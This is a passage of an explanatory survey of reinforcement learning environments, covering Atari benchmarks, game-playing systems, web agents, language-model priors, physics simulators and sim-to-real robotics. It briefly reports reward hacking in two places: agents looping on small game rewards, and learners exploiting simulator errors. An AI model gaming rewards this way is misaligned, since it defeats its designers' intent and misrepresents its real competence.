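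A more basic flaw was that ALE had no randomness. A game always started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result, so a program could score well by memorizing a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues describe one such program, the Brute, which repeats the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

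Their remedy was "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at each frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. On Space Invaders the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148, and DQN's hardly changed. DQN had therefore learned to respond to the screen, but for several years researchers couldn't reliably use the benchmark to distinguish such a system from one that had memorized its moves.

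Machado and colleagues compared DQN with the linear Blob-PROST method on 60 games, with sticky actions switched on. After 10 million frames, DQN was ahead on fewer than 20% of the games. It had caught up by 100 million frames, and at the end of training each method was ahead on the same number of games. DQN's main advantage was that nobody had to design its features, but it needed a great deal of training. Neither method made much progress on Asteroids, Pitfall or Tennis.

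Some of the games also allow reward hacking, because a system can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a human player would see as the point of the game.

### Playing in real time

ALE also removes time pressure, because the game pauses until the program chooses its next action. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) restored that pressure by building a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick while a camera films a small screen. The whole system costs less than $1,000. The team, which includes Richard Sutton, works mostly at Keen Technologies, the company of the game programmer John Carmack.

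The robot and camera make the playing physical, but the games still run in ALE's software, at the console's normal 60 frames a second. That software also provides the score and displays the reward beside the game as a pattern of black and white squares that the camera can read.

Training on real hardware would have involved mechanical failures like those in the team's first designs. Plastic gears in the motors wore out, screws came loose, and the robot's jerky movements ruined joysticks that last for years in human hands. With metal gears, smoother motion and an automatic cutoff that stops power when a motor strains, the machines ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

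The robot takes about 165 milliseconds, or about ten frames of the game, to respond to a signal on the screen, not counting the time a neural network takes to choose an action. Javed and colleagues still trained an algorithm related to DQN on six games, four or five times each, in about 145 hours. The runs averaged five or six hours, compared with the 38 days of play that DQN used, but they don't show that the robot plays as well as DQN did. Other researchers have taught systems some Atari games from two hours of play, so better algorithms can replace much of what a fast emulator provides.

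Javed and colleagues also tested policies on a different copy of the robot from the one used in training. They found that even small differences between the conditions of training and use could make the policies play much worse.

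## Why did richer game worlds not produce general agents?

The deep Q-network learned dozens of Atari games, but DeepMind had to train a new network for each one. Between 2016 and 2021, several laboratories tried an obvious remedy, which was to train a single system in many more worlds, or much richer ones, using far more computing than anyone had used on Atari. Their systems beat champions at individual games, but none became a general agent, meaning one that can use what it learned elsewhere to take on an unfamiliar task. These efforts are about as close as the field has come to testing whether a lack of environments was holding it back.

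### Board games come with a perfect simulator

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Plaat recalls that specialists had expected such a win to take at least another ten years. Go is very hard for people, but it is close to an ideal training environment. As with chess, a program can simulate the rules perfectly and tell who won. The system can also play against itself, so it always has an opponent of its own strength.

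AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, relied on all of this and used no human games. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which runs from −1 for an expected loss to 1 for an expected win. It learns as follows:

1. Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play on a copy of the board. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have done well so far and moves it has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value.
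2. The program chooses its move according to π, the share of the lines that began with each move.
3. It plays both sides to the end and records the result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

The first term pulls the predicted value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards the choices of the search. If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but 40% of the lines searched begin with it, the update raises that probability. Search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network keeps training on slightly stronger play than its own.

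To train AlphaZero to play chess, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. AlphaZero then won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. The same algorithm also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and supplied the rules of each.

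### Thousands of years of Dota and StarCraft

Richer game worlds were arriving quickly. Microsoft's Project Malmo had made Minecraft a platform for AI experiments. In the same week of December 2016, DeepMind made its Quake-based platform public and OpenAI launched a platform called Universe (Kaufman, 2016, *OpenAI Rolls Out Virtual World, Google Opens DeepMind Lab*). In 2017, Unity released tools for building training worlds in its engine, and DeepMind and the games company Blizzard opened StarCraft II to researchers.

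OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes and see only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes the resulting system, OpenAI Five. It played against copies of itself for ten months and accumulated about 45,000 years of play, equivalent to 54,000 games running nonstop over that period. At its largest, training used more than 1,500 GPUs, and tens of thousands of processor cores ran the game. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, in both games of a match. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

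The system played a restricted version of Dota, with 17 of the game's 117 characters, and received the positions of units as numbers instead of extracting them from the screen image. When the publisher changed the game's rules or the researchers changed the network's inputs, the researchers had to transfer what the old network had learned to a new one to avoid restarting training.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes its training. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded human games. A league of agents then played one another for 44 days, with 32 specialized chips for each agent in training. Some of these agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. By the end, AlphaStar was rated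 above 99.8% of ranked players with each of the game's three races, using a separate network for each. In smaller experiments, agents trained without the human games were far weaker.

Neither system could play the other's game, or any third game, without new training. OpenAI reused its Dota training software to teach a simulated robot hand to turn a block, and the policy then worked on a physical hand. But the hand's network was trained from scratch, so the project reused OpenAI's methods but none of the skills learned in Dota.

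*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) lists what the successes of the time had in common: almost unlimited practice, a simplified problem, systems that could play against themselves, and a reward that was frequent or hard to game. Few tasks outside games have all of these. Even within one game, the learned skill could be narrow. In one experiment Irpan describes, pairs of agents learned laser tag together, but agents from different training runs played badly against each other, even though the runs differed only in their random numbers.

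### An attempt to turn all software into an environment

OpenAI had a more direct plan for generality than mastering one hard game. It released Gym, the shared interface for environments, in April 2016 and Universe in December. On the day Universe launched, Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter that the effort spent on it suggested a new strategic contest over environments and computing rather than fixed datasets (Clark, 2016, *Issue 19*).

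Universe ran a program on a remote desktop. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements, so in principle it could use any software that a person can. OpenAI's announcement, *Universe* (2016), describes the goal as a single agent that uses its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly. It gives AlphaGo as an example of a system without this ability, since nobody could explain a different board game to AlphaGo and expect it to play. OpenAI modelled the project on ImageNet, hoping that a benchmark far beyond current methods would draw researchers to work on it.

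OpenAI's Universe release contained 1,000 games written in Flash, a format then common on websites, but only 100 of them came with a reward. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a network to read the score from the screen. Universe also included 80 small browser tasks called Mini World of Bits, which ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in an imitation email program. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built offline copies of real websites, where an agent could practise tasks such as booking a flight without contacting a real airline.

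Some early results were good. An agent learned Pong in an hour and scored 17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People scored only −11 because the game ran at four times its normal speed. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. But on some browser tasks it never reached the reward, and agents succeeded only by imitating recordings of people.

OpenAI had promised that within weeks it would release a benchmark for transfer between tasks. By early 2018 Irpan had heard secondhand that Universe was too difficult and that little had come of it. OpenAI's code page for Universe now directs visitors to its replacement, Gym Retro, which narrowed the project from general software to emulators and offered more than 1,000 games from old consoles.

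Emulators did not produce general agents either. According to OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), existing algorithms did very well at games like Gradius, where shooting each enemy earns points and quick reactions are enough. They struggled when rewards were rare or a game required planning more than a few seconds ahead. OpenAI's contest that spring tested only transfer between levels of one game, Sonic the Hedgehog, and the announcement describes transfer between different games as the harder problem still to be studied.

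By the end of 2020 even Gym had no active maintainer, according to the Farama Foundation, the group that took it over.

### Why the web agents failed

Universe lacked the speed that had made emulators useful. Its programs ran in real time and didn't pause while the agent chose an action, and over the public internet an agent took about 150 milliseconds to react. This made experiments slower and learning harder, but it can't be the main reason Universe didn't produce general agents. Irpan reports that the best Atari method of 2017 needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to beat the human score on a typical game. OpenAI typically ran 32 copies of a game at once, so that much play would have taken under three hours.

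Rare rewards were a much bigger obstacle. Suppose that booking a flight takes ten correct actions in a row, that the agent has 20 options at each step, and that the only reward comes at the end. Random clicking would succeed about once in ten trillion (20¹⁰) attempts. With a thousand copies of the website, each running one attempt every ten seconds, the first success would take more than 3,000 years on average.

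More copies hardly help with numbers like these. If a designer added a reward for each correct step, the agent would find the whole sequence in only about 200 attempts, but someone would have to write those rewards for every task. Prior knowledge would help almost as much. An agent that could read the page and narrow the 20 options to two sensible ones would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, and the thousand copies would make that many in less than half a minute.

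Andrej Karpathy, who led the browser work at OpenAI, gives a similar account. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), that the project came "way too early". An agent pressing keys and clicking at random found too few rewards to learn from, however much computing it used. He says it lacked the representational power that language models now get from pretraining. He also regards the field's years of reinforcement learning on games as a misstep, because he never saw how games would lead to an agent that could do something like an accountant's job.

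Other researchers found ways around the problem on small tasks. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, observe that one mistake can ruin a whole sequence of actions on the web, and that learning stalls when an agent never finds a sequence that succeeds. They used human demonstrations to limit the kinds of action the agent tried at each step. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) is a stronger counterexample because its agent reached a 100% success rate on several difficult World of Bits tasks without demonstrations. It handled forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions.

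Agents could learn tasks in a browser from scratch when researchers arranged the practice carefully. They mastered families of practice tasks, but none could do anything useful on an arbitrary website.

### Was prior knowledge the missing input?

In his essay *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning whatever the system knows before it starts. For decades researchers worked on algorithms and began every experiment with a network that had no prior knowledge. Gym, Universe and World of Bits corrected the neglect of environments. Yao thinks building these environments was a good plan but an incomplete one, because it lacked the priors that language pretraining later supplied.

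Yao describes a complication in his own argument. Pretraining on text prepared models well for conversation but much less well for playing games or using computers. He had trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and then couldn't play a new one. A person in the same game would reason before acting that the dungeon is dangerous, so a weapon would help, and that since none is in sight, one may be in a locked chest.

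Yao's remedy was to let the model write out such thoughts as extra actions that don't affect the game. In classical theory, this should make learning harder. He compares it to choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but adding endless empty boxes reduces that to zero. He suggests that thinking helps because a pretrained model has already seen which thoughts tend to be useful, although he admits he can't fully explain it. Yao counts the added thoughts as a change to the environment, so even by his account, priors alone were not enough.

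On the small browser tasks, agents later improved because of better models rather than better environments. The comparison is fairly direct because the tasks stayed much the same while the agents changed. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023), Kim, Baldi and McAleer gave a pretrained language model an expanded set of the tasks and prompted it to criticize and revise its own plans. With no reward and only a handful of demonstrations per task, it did about as well as the best specially trained system, which had needed tens of thousands of demonstrations.

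Experiments with people also support Yao's view. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, a Berkeley study cited in Andrey Kurenkov's *How to fix reinforcement learning* (The Gradient, 2018), used a simple game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door. The game was then redrawn so that the objects no longer looked like what they were, but the rules stayed the same. People finished the ordinary version in a minute or two but needed about 20 minutes when the new graphics hid all the usual clues. A reinforcement learning agent needed millions of actions either way, and the new graphics made little difference to it because it had no prior knowledge of the objects.

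That study shows that prior knowledge makes people fast, but not that text is the best source of it, and much of what the players used was visual. People were still far quicker than the agent in the disguised game, so they had some further advantage, perhaps more general knowledge or a better way of learning.

An explanation is easier to find after pretrained agents start working, and Yao himself quotes Steve Jobs's remark that one can connect the dots only by looking backward. But Kurenkov had already argued in 2018 that reinforcement learning was flawed because it started from nothing. His proposed remedies were mainly ways of carrying experience from one task to another. He was right that the lack of prior experience mattered, but he did not foresee that ordinary internet text would do so much to make up for it.

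The need for human knowledge has sometimes proved temporary, too. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but AlphaZero learned entirely through self-play. In Minecraft, OpenAI's 2022 agent learned from about 70,000 hours of online video before it practised, while DeepMind's DreamerV3 collected diamonds a year later with no human examples. However, each of these systems learned to pursue a clear goal in a single world, where enough practice can replace prior knowledge. General agents also have to cope with worlds they have not practised in.

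### Was there simply too little variety?

A defender of environments could argue that nobody had tried enough of them. Universe had only about 100 Flash games with a score, a tiny collection compared with ImageNet. Irpan accepted in 2018 that training on a wide enough range of environments should in principle produce generalization, but he doubted that the methods of the time were strong enough. Two years later, Tessler argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had overcome most of Irpan's objections and could train agents that generalized to unseen domains.

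DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, is the best test of that reply. A program generated three-dimensional landscapes of blocks and ramps, and games to play in them, such as holding a purple cube or keeping an opponent out of sight. Each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The agents had no language pretraining, but they earned some reward on almost every new task that was possible, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that DeepMind had kept out of training.

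The XLand results count against any claim that generalization requires knowledge from text. But every XLand task used the same simulated body, kinds of objects and small language for goals, and the results give no evidence that the agents could have played StarCraft or filled in a form. Variety made the agents general over roughly the range of worlds that the program could generate, so people would have had to design much of what makes new worlds different to extend that range.

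SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, used fewer game worlds than Universe but started with much more prior knowledge. Like an agent in Universe, it looks at the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini, Google's large language model, which DeepMind trained further on recordings of people following instructions in about a dozen games and research environments. DeepMind reported about twice the success rate of the first SIMA, from 2024, which was not built on such a model. SIMA 2 also carried out instructions in games it had not been trained on, including ASKA, a Viking survival game.

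DeepMind changed the training as well as the core between the two versions of SIMA, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the core. Even so, SIMA 2 came closer than Universe did to what OpenAI had wanted in 2016, with about a hundredth as many games. Yao's account predicts this result, which a shortage of variety can't easily explain.

A lack of prior knowledge therefore explains the failure of the web and game agents better than a lack of variety does, although XLand shows that variety also had an effect. DeepMind found that Gemini needed practice in games before it could play them well. SIMA 2 first learned from people, then improved further by practising tasks that another Gemini model set and scored. This kind of practice would have been almost useless to the agents of 2016, because they could not have read the instructions.

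## What can physics simulators teach a robot, and what can they not?

AlphaZero practised on the real game of chess, but a robot that practises in a physics simulator gets only an approximation of the place where it will work. That approximation is good enough to teach robots to walk over rough ground but much less reliable for teaching them to handle objects, mostly because of what happens when two surfaces touch.

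### One step of a simulator

A physics simulator advances time in small steps, often a few thousandths of a second long. It stores the robot's state as a list of joint angles and joint velocities. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the technical documentation of a simulator that many robotics researchers use, describes a longer version of this sequence:

1. The program uses the joint angles to work out where every part of the robot is.
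2. It adds up the forces it already knows, such as gravity and the torques (turning forces) from the motors.
3. It looks for places where two bodies touch.
4. It calculates the forces at those contacts, which push the surfaces apart and resist sliding.
5. It calculates the acceleration of every joint.
6. It uses the accelerations to update the velocities, and the velocities to update the angles.

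The fifth step is Newton's second law for a jointed body:

M a + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here M is the inertia, a the joint acceleration, c the effect of gravity and rotation, and τ the motor torques. The contact forces are f, and Jᵀ converts them into torques at the joints. Everything except f follows from standard formulas.

Finding the contacts alone takes a lot of computation. A scene with 100 shapes has 4,950 pairs that might touch, so the program rules out most of them with quick tests. It also simplifies the shapes. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces an irregular object with its convex hull, the shape it would have under tightly stretched wrapping. A mug's hull has no hollow and no gap behind the handle, so a simulated finger can't go through the handle unless somebody has built the mug out of several convex pieces.

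Contact forces are even harder to compute. Suppose a 1 kg ball is falling at 2 metres a second, 1 cm above the floor, and each simulation step lasts 10 milliseconds. Without a contact force, the ball ends the step about 1 cm below the floor. An older remedy treats the floor as a stiff spring. For the ball to sink only a tenth of a millimetre at rest, the spring needs a stiffness of about 100,000 newtons per metre. With steps longer than about 6 milliseconds, the simulation becomes unstable, and the ball bounces higher each time until it flies away. A stiffer floor needs even shorter steps.

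Another approach requires that the surfaces at each contact either separate, with no force between them, or press together without separating. With friction at many contacts, finding forces that obey this rule exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

### How MuJoCo made contact cheap

Todorov, Erez and Tassa (2012) introduced MuJoCo, a simulator that combined roboticists' efficient formulas for jointed bodies with faster calculations of contact. They believed that computers were already powerful enough and that simulation software was the limiting factor.

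Todorov, in *Convex and analytically-invertible dynamics with contacts and constraints*, explains how MuJoCo relaxes the either-or rule. For one contact without friction, the program looks for the impulse f (the force multiplied by the length of the step) that minimizes

½(A + R)f² + f(v⁻ − v*), with f ≥ 0

Here v⁻ is the velocity the contact would have without the impulse, v* is the desired velocity, A is the change in velocity per unit of impulse, and R makes the contact slightly soft. For the falling ball, A is 1, v⁻ is about −2.1 and v* is 0. With R at 0.01, the best impulse is about 2.08, which leaves the ball still moving down at 2 cm a second.

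With many contacts, f becomes a list of numbers, and friction limits each sideways force to a fraction of the force pressing the surfaces together. The problem remains convex, so it has a single lowest point that a program can reach by always moving downhill. Todorov reports that one step for a simulated humanoid with ten contacts took a tenth of a millisecond. The simulation was stable with 10-millisecond steps, so it ran at 100 times real time on one processor core.

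The softness is partly a compromise, but real materials also give a little, and engineers often make robot fingertips soft on purpose. Todorov admits, though, that the contact models in these simulators describe the observed behavior of contact rather than deriving it from the properties of the materials. The only way to validate them is to measure real robots touching real objects, which he says people rarely do.

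A simulator's accuracy matters more for training a robot than for making a film or a game. *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021) points out that simulators built for entertainment sometimes ignore the forces on spinning bodies or change velocities directly to keep a scene stable. A learning system can exploit these errors, which amounts to reward hacking.

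MuJoCo became a standard tool of deep RL. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) extended the ideas behind DQN from button presses to continuous motions and solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with one algorithm. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of benchmark tasks built on MuJoCo.

MuJoCo also cost money for years. Freethink's *DeepMind's pricey robot simulator is now available for free* puts the price at hundreds or thousands of dollars a year, depending on the licence. *PyBullet Gymperium*, a free replacement for Gym's MuJoCo tasks, criticises the originals because nobody could run them for more than 30 days without a licence. OpenAI heard the same complaint from many Gym users and released a free alternative, Roboschool, which ran on the open-source Bullet engine. DeepMind bought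 MuJoCo and made it free in October 2021, then published the full source code in May 2022. Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool (2022), in *Open-sourcing MuJoCo*, argue that users can't modify closed simulators, and that academic ones often suffer when their maintainers graduate.

MuJoCo's paid licence probably slowed students and small groups more than it slowed the field as a whole. Free substitutes existed, large laboratories could pay, and the simulator had been around for three years before Lillicrap and colleagues published their algorithm.

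### Chips that produce experience

Most simulators of the 2010s ran on CPUs, while the neural network ran on a GPU. Moving data between the two could take far longer than the GPU's own work. Isaac Gym, which NVIDIA released in 2021, ran the physics, the scoring and the learning on the GPU. Brax did something similar on Google's own AI chips, and MuJoCo later gained GPU versions called MJX and MuJoCo Warp. Newton, a newer open-source engine from NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research, can use MuJoCo as one of its solvers, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*.

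Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues show the gain most clearly in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, to follow commands for speed and direction over slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Fifty times a second, the policy received the robot's motion, its joint positions and 108 measurements of the ground's height, and sent a target position to each joint. The reward had nine terms, some of which rewarded following the command while others penalized jerky motion or knocking a knee against a step.

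The terrain was divided into levels of difficulty, with steps that rose from 5 cm at the easiest level to 20 cm at the hardest. A robot that walked off its eight-metre square started the next attempt on a harder level, while one that covered less than half the required distance moved down a level. Robots that completed the hardest level went back to a random one, so they kept practising on easier ground.

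The run used 4,096 simulated robots, each making 24 decisions between network updates, for 1,500 updates. The total was about 147 million decisions, which would take one robot 34 days of walking at 50 decisions a second. Training took less than 20 minutes on a single workstation GPU, so the simulation produced experience about 2,500 times faster than one real robot could.

Each simulated robot practised for only 12 minutes, and may have run slower than real time. Almost all of the gain came from the number of copies. A team that wants ten times as much walking practice can therefore buy more computing power instead of more robots.

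Training time fell almost proportionally as simulated robots were added, up to about 4,000, after which the gains shrank. With the total data per update fixed, adding robots meant a shorter stretch of motion from each one, and the algorithm worked poorly with less than about half a second. Contact also slowed the simulation, which took about twice as long at the start, when the robots were crowded together and kept falling, as at the end.

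A robot can learn to walk without a simulator. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught a small four-legged robot called Minitaur in the real world, using an algorithm that needed only a modest number of trials. They warn, however, that tuning an algorithm through repeated runs can be impractical on legged robots, which extensive trial and error can damage. Rudin and colleagues needed repeated runs because their policies often made the robot drag a leg or hold its body too high until the researchers adjusted the weights in the reward. A simulator let them test each adjustment in minutes.

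### Closing the sim-to-real gap

A policy that works in a simulator may fail on the physical machine. Roboticists call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used a simulator to train OpenAI's five-fingered, 24-joint robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. The simulated hand differed greatly from the real one. Tendons pull the real hand's joints, but the simulator applied torque to them directly and treated every surface as perfectly rigid. The team's main remedy was domain randomization, which changes the physics slightly for every attempt. Training then maximizes the average reward over many simulated worlds, and the real world may resemble another of these variations.

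For each attempt, the program multiplied object sizes by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, masses by 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and joint damping by 0.3 to 3. It also delayed actions, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the block with small random forces. For the camera system, it varied colours, textures and lighting.

A policy that acts the same way in every possible world may be too cautious in most of them. The network controlling the hand therefore had a memory, so it could adapt to whatever the first movements of an attempt revealed about how heavy the block was or how quickly a finger responded.

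Andrychowicz and colleagues used 6,144 processor cores to generate about two years of simulated practice per hour. This was only about seven times the rate that Rudin and colleagues later got from one GPU, although a hand has more complicated contacts than a walking robot. On the physical hand, the policy completed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with zero for a policy trained without randomization.

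The next task was solving a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, so the network only had to learn to carry them out. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated the randomization in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training starts with a single version of the physics. The program widens a parameter's range when the policy does well at the edge of that range, and narrows it when the policy does badly there. Training gets harder as the policy improves, and nobody has to choose the final ranges by hand.

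Akkaya and colleagues also made the simulator more accurate. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, recorded the joint positions, and adjusted the simulation to reduce the difference. They added simulated tendons and pulleys because the real fingers bend first at one joint and then at the next. These changes improved performance significantly. The physical hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts on scrambles that needed 15 face turns, but only 20% on the hardest, which needed 26.

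Motors can be harder to describe with equations than the rest of a robot. ANYmal's motors contain springs, so their torque depends on what the motor was doing a moment earlier. Researchers at ETH Zurich trained a small neural network on recordings from the real motors to predict the torque each command will produce, and the simulator uses this network in place of a formula. Rudin and colleagues used such a motor model, varied the friction of the ground between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise at levels measured on the real robot, and pushed each simulated robot every ten seconds.

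The pushes addressed a known weakness. OpenAI had found that walkers trained only to move forward in its earlier simulated tasks often fell after a small push. They had learned one repeated motion and had no experience of recovering when something disrupted it.

The physical ANYmal could climb and descend stairs and cross obstacles with the policy from the 20-minute run. Rudin and colleagues had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres a second because the ground map it built from laser measurements was far from perfect. They report success rates only for the simulator, where the robot managed nearly every flight of stairs with steps up to 20 cm high.

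Other ETH work is better evidence that walking learned in simulation transfers to real robots. One policy trained for 12 hours to cross very uneven ground without seeing it. Another trained for 120 hours using two networks: a teacher that receives exact information about the simulated ground, and a student that learns to imitate the teacher from imperfect sensor readings. With this method, ANYmal completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

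### Why feet are easier than hands

The roboticist Ken Goldberg says in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that simulation works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation, the handling of objects. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells package-sorting robots and improves them with data from their daily work, so he has a commercial interest in favouring real-world data over simulation. But the physical reasons he gives are sound.

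A walking robot touches its surroundings mostly with its feet. Rudin and colleagues needed to check only the feet, shanks, knees and body for contact. The ground usually doesn't move, and the robot's own weight and dimensions are known. A foot that lands a centimetre from its target rarely matters, because the next step can correct the error.

A robot hand has to control an object as well as itself, often through several small contacts at once. The object may be heavier than it looks, and it can slip, bend or roll. A slight error in friction may change whether the object stays in the grip, and once a glass has fallen, the hand can't correct the mistake.

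Tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly when bodies collide, both in simulation and, according to MuJoCo's documentation, in the real world. Two real throws of a die diverge just as a real throw and a simulated one do. A policy can still succeed without accurate prediction if it observes the outcome and corrects its movements often enough. Walking allows many such corrections, but a hand often can't detect that an object has begun to slip until it is too late to correct its grip.

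Touch would help, but it is hard to simulate. OpenAI's hand had pressure sensors in its fingertips, but Andrychowicz and colleagues chose not to use them. Each sensor measured the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, which also changed with the temperature and the weather. A simulator can easily compute whether a finger is touching a block, but not the sensor's reading. Simulation-trained hands have therefore often worked without the sense of touch that people rely on whenever they hold something.

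Building the scenes is also much more work. Rudin and colleagues generated all their terrain from five basic types and a few numbers, such as the height of a step. A kitchen needs a separate model of every object, with its shape, weight, friction, hinges and contents. Even for a single Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues modelled 26 pieces that could press against one another and give slightly, because a face on a real cube can turn before its neighbour is perfectly aligned.

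### Letting language models write the scenes

Language models can do some of the work of setting up simulated training. Eureka, a 2023 system from NVIDIA and several universities, gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's code. GPT-4 wrote several possible reward functions, Eureka trained a policy with each, and GPT-4 revised the rewards based on the results. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. RoboGen, also from 2023, used a language model to propose tasks, choose three-dimensional objects and arrange them in a scene.

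Such systems can produce far more varied practice than a person could write. However, a language model has no measurement of how slippery a particular plate is, and an automatically written reward can still reinforce the wrong behavior. These systems mainly reduce the programming work, and people still have to make the physical measurements.

A pretrained model can also help adjust the physics. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses one to guide domain randomization, partly by judging how realistic the simulated images look. The paper compares this method with plain randomization and with the automatic kind that OpenAI used, on tasks that include the two below.

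| Task and method | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing, plain | 93.2% | 71.5% |
| Picking up and placing, automatic | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Picking up and placing, model-guided | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Stacking, plain | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| Stacking, automatic | 85.3% | 65.1% |
| Stacking, model-guided | 93.1% | 85.7% |

For picking and placing, the scores differ by less than four points in simulation but by more than 20 on the robot. For stacking, automatic randomization scored lower than plain randomization in simulation but higher on the robot. Developers therefore can't tell from simulated scores alone which policy will transfer, and they still need physical tests.

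These figures need independent confirmation. Over all six tasks, the model-guided system averaged 78.2% on the robot. The best competing method, DrEureka, averaged 65.1%. DrEureka is a successor to Eureka that also writes the ranges for randomization. According to the paper, the gains were largest on tasks with a lot of contact, but one of its two examples is a gain of only 9.4 points, which is below the average gain of 13.1.

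Simulated practice can also supplement real recordings. In 2025 researchers from NVIDIA, the University of Texas at Austin and other institutions reported that training on both raised real-world performance by an average of 38% over training on real recordings alone, even when the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones. The simulator adds variety, but real recordings are still needed to show the robot how objects actually respond.

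### What simulators still limit in 2026

Robots no longer need a better simulator to learn to walk on firm ground. Developers can generate the terrain, buy the computing needed for practice, and correct most of the simulator's remaining errors with randomization and a model of the motors. Hardware or a poor view of the ground, such as ANYmal's imperfect map, more often limits walking robots.

Simple handling of solid objects is partly solved. *DexLink* (2026) reports policies trained entirely in simulation that grasped and lifted a mug, a mustard bottle, a cup and a toy block with a real robot hand. The cup and the block had not appeared in training. But the test included only ten attempts per object, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. Researchers are also trying to use simulation to train robots for harder tasks, including using tools in *SimToolReal* (2026) and handling objects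 with the whole body in *COWBOY* (2026).

The methods have changed less than the goals. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which starts from a single human demonstration, largely follows the approach of 2018, with a better camera system and a safety layer. Its training program still varies mass and friction, delays observations and adds noise to the object's position. The safety layer is a separate controller that limits joint speed and prevents collisions, and its developers say it averted a hardware failure.

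Simulators still limit robots on tasks that depend on force and touch. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) says that gripping with a chosen force and turning an object within the hand remain hard to transfer from simulation to real robots, because touch is poorly simulated, motor models are inaccurate and the contact physics has errors. For cloth, food and cables, simulators must also model deformation.

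Some of the missing software now exists. Newton can calculate contact between irregular shapes and spread the pressure over an area, which MuJoCo's own collision system can't do. Genesis World's *Theory and Modeling* describes separate solvers for rigid and soft materials, and a program that exchanges forces between them. Someone still has to measure how a particular towel folds or how a tomato deforms when squeezed, and detailed models take longer to run.

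More chips alone can't fix these errors, and better simulators might not be enough either. OpenAI's engineers had to rebuild parts of their robot hand because its tendons kept wearing out, and a robot without good touch sensors would lack information even after training in perfect physics. The case that simulators limit progress is therefore strongest for handling delicate and soft objects, where the simulated physics is known to be wrong. It is weaker for household work in general, which also needs better hands and many more scenes. For both, the main substitute for simulation is practice or recordings from physical robots, which more chips can't provide.

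## How short of data are robots?

The recordings that could make up for poor simulation are scarce. In an August 2025 editorial, Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest dataset of remotely operated robots reported at the time held about one year of recordings. The 100,000-year figure is a poor guide to how long the shortage will last. Collections have grown quickly since the editorial, mostly because companies began recording people instead of robots, and the value of an hour of recording depends heavily on what it shows.

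### What a robot recording contains

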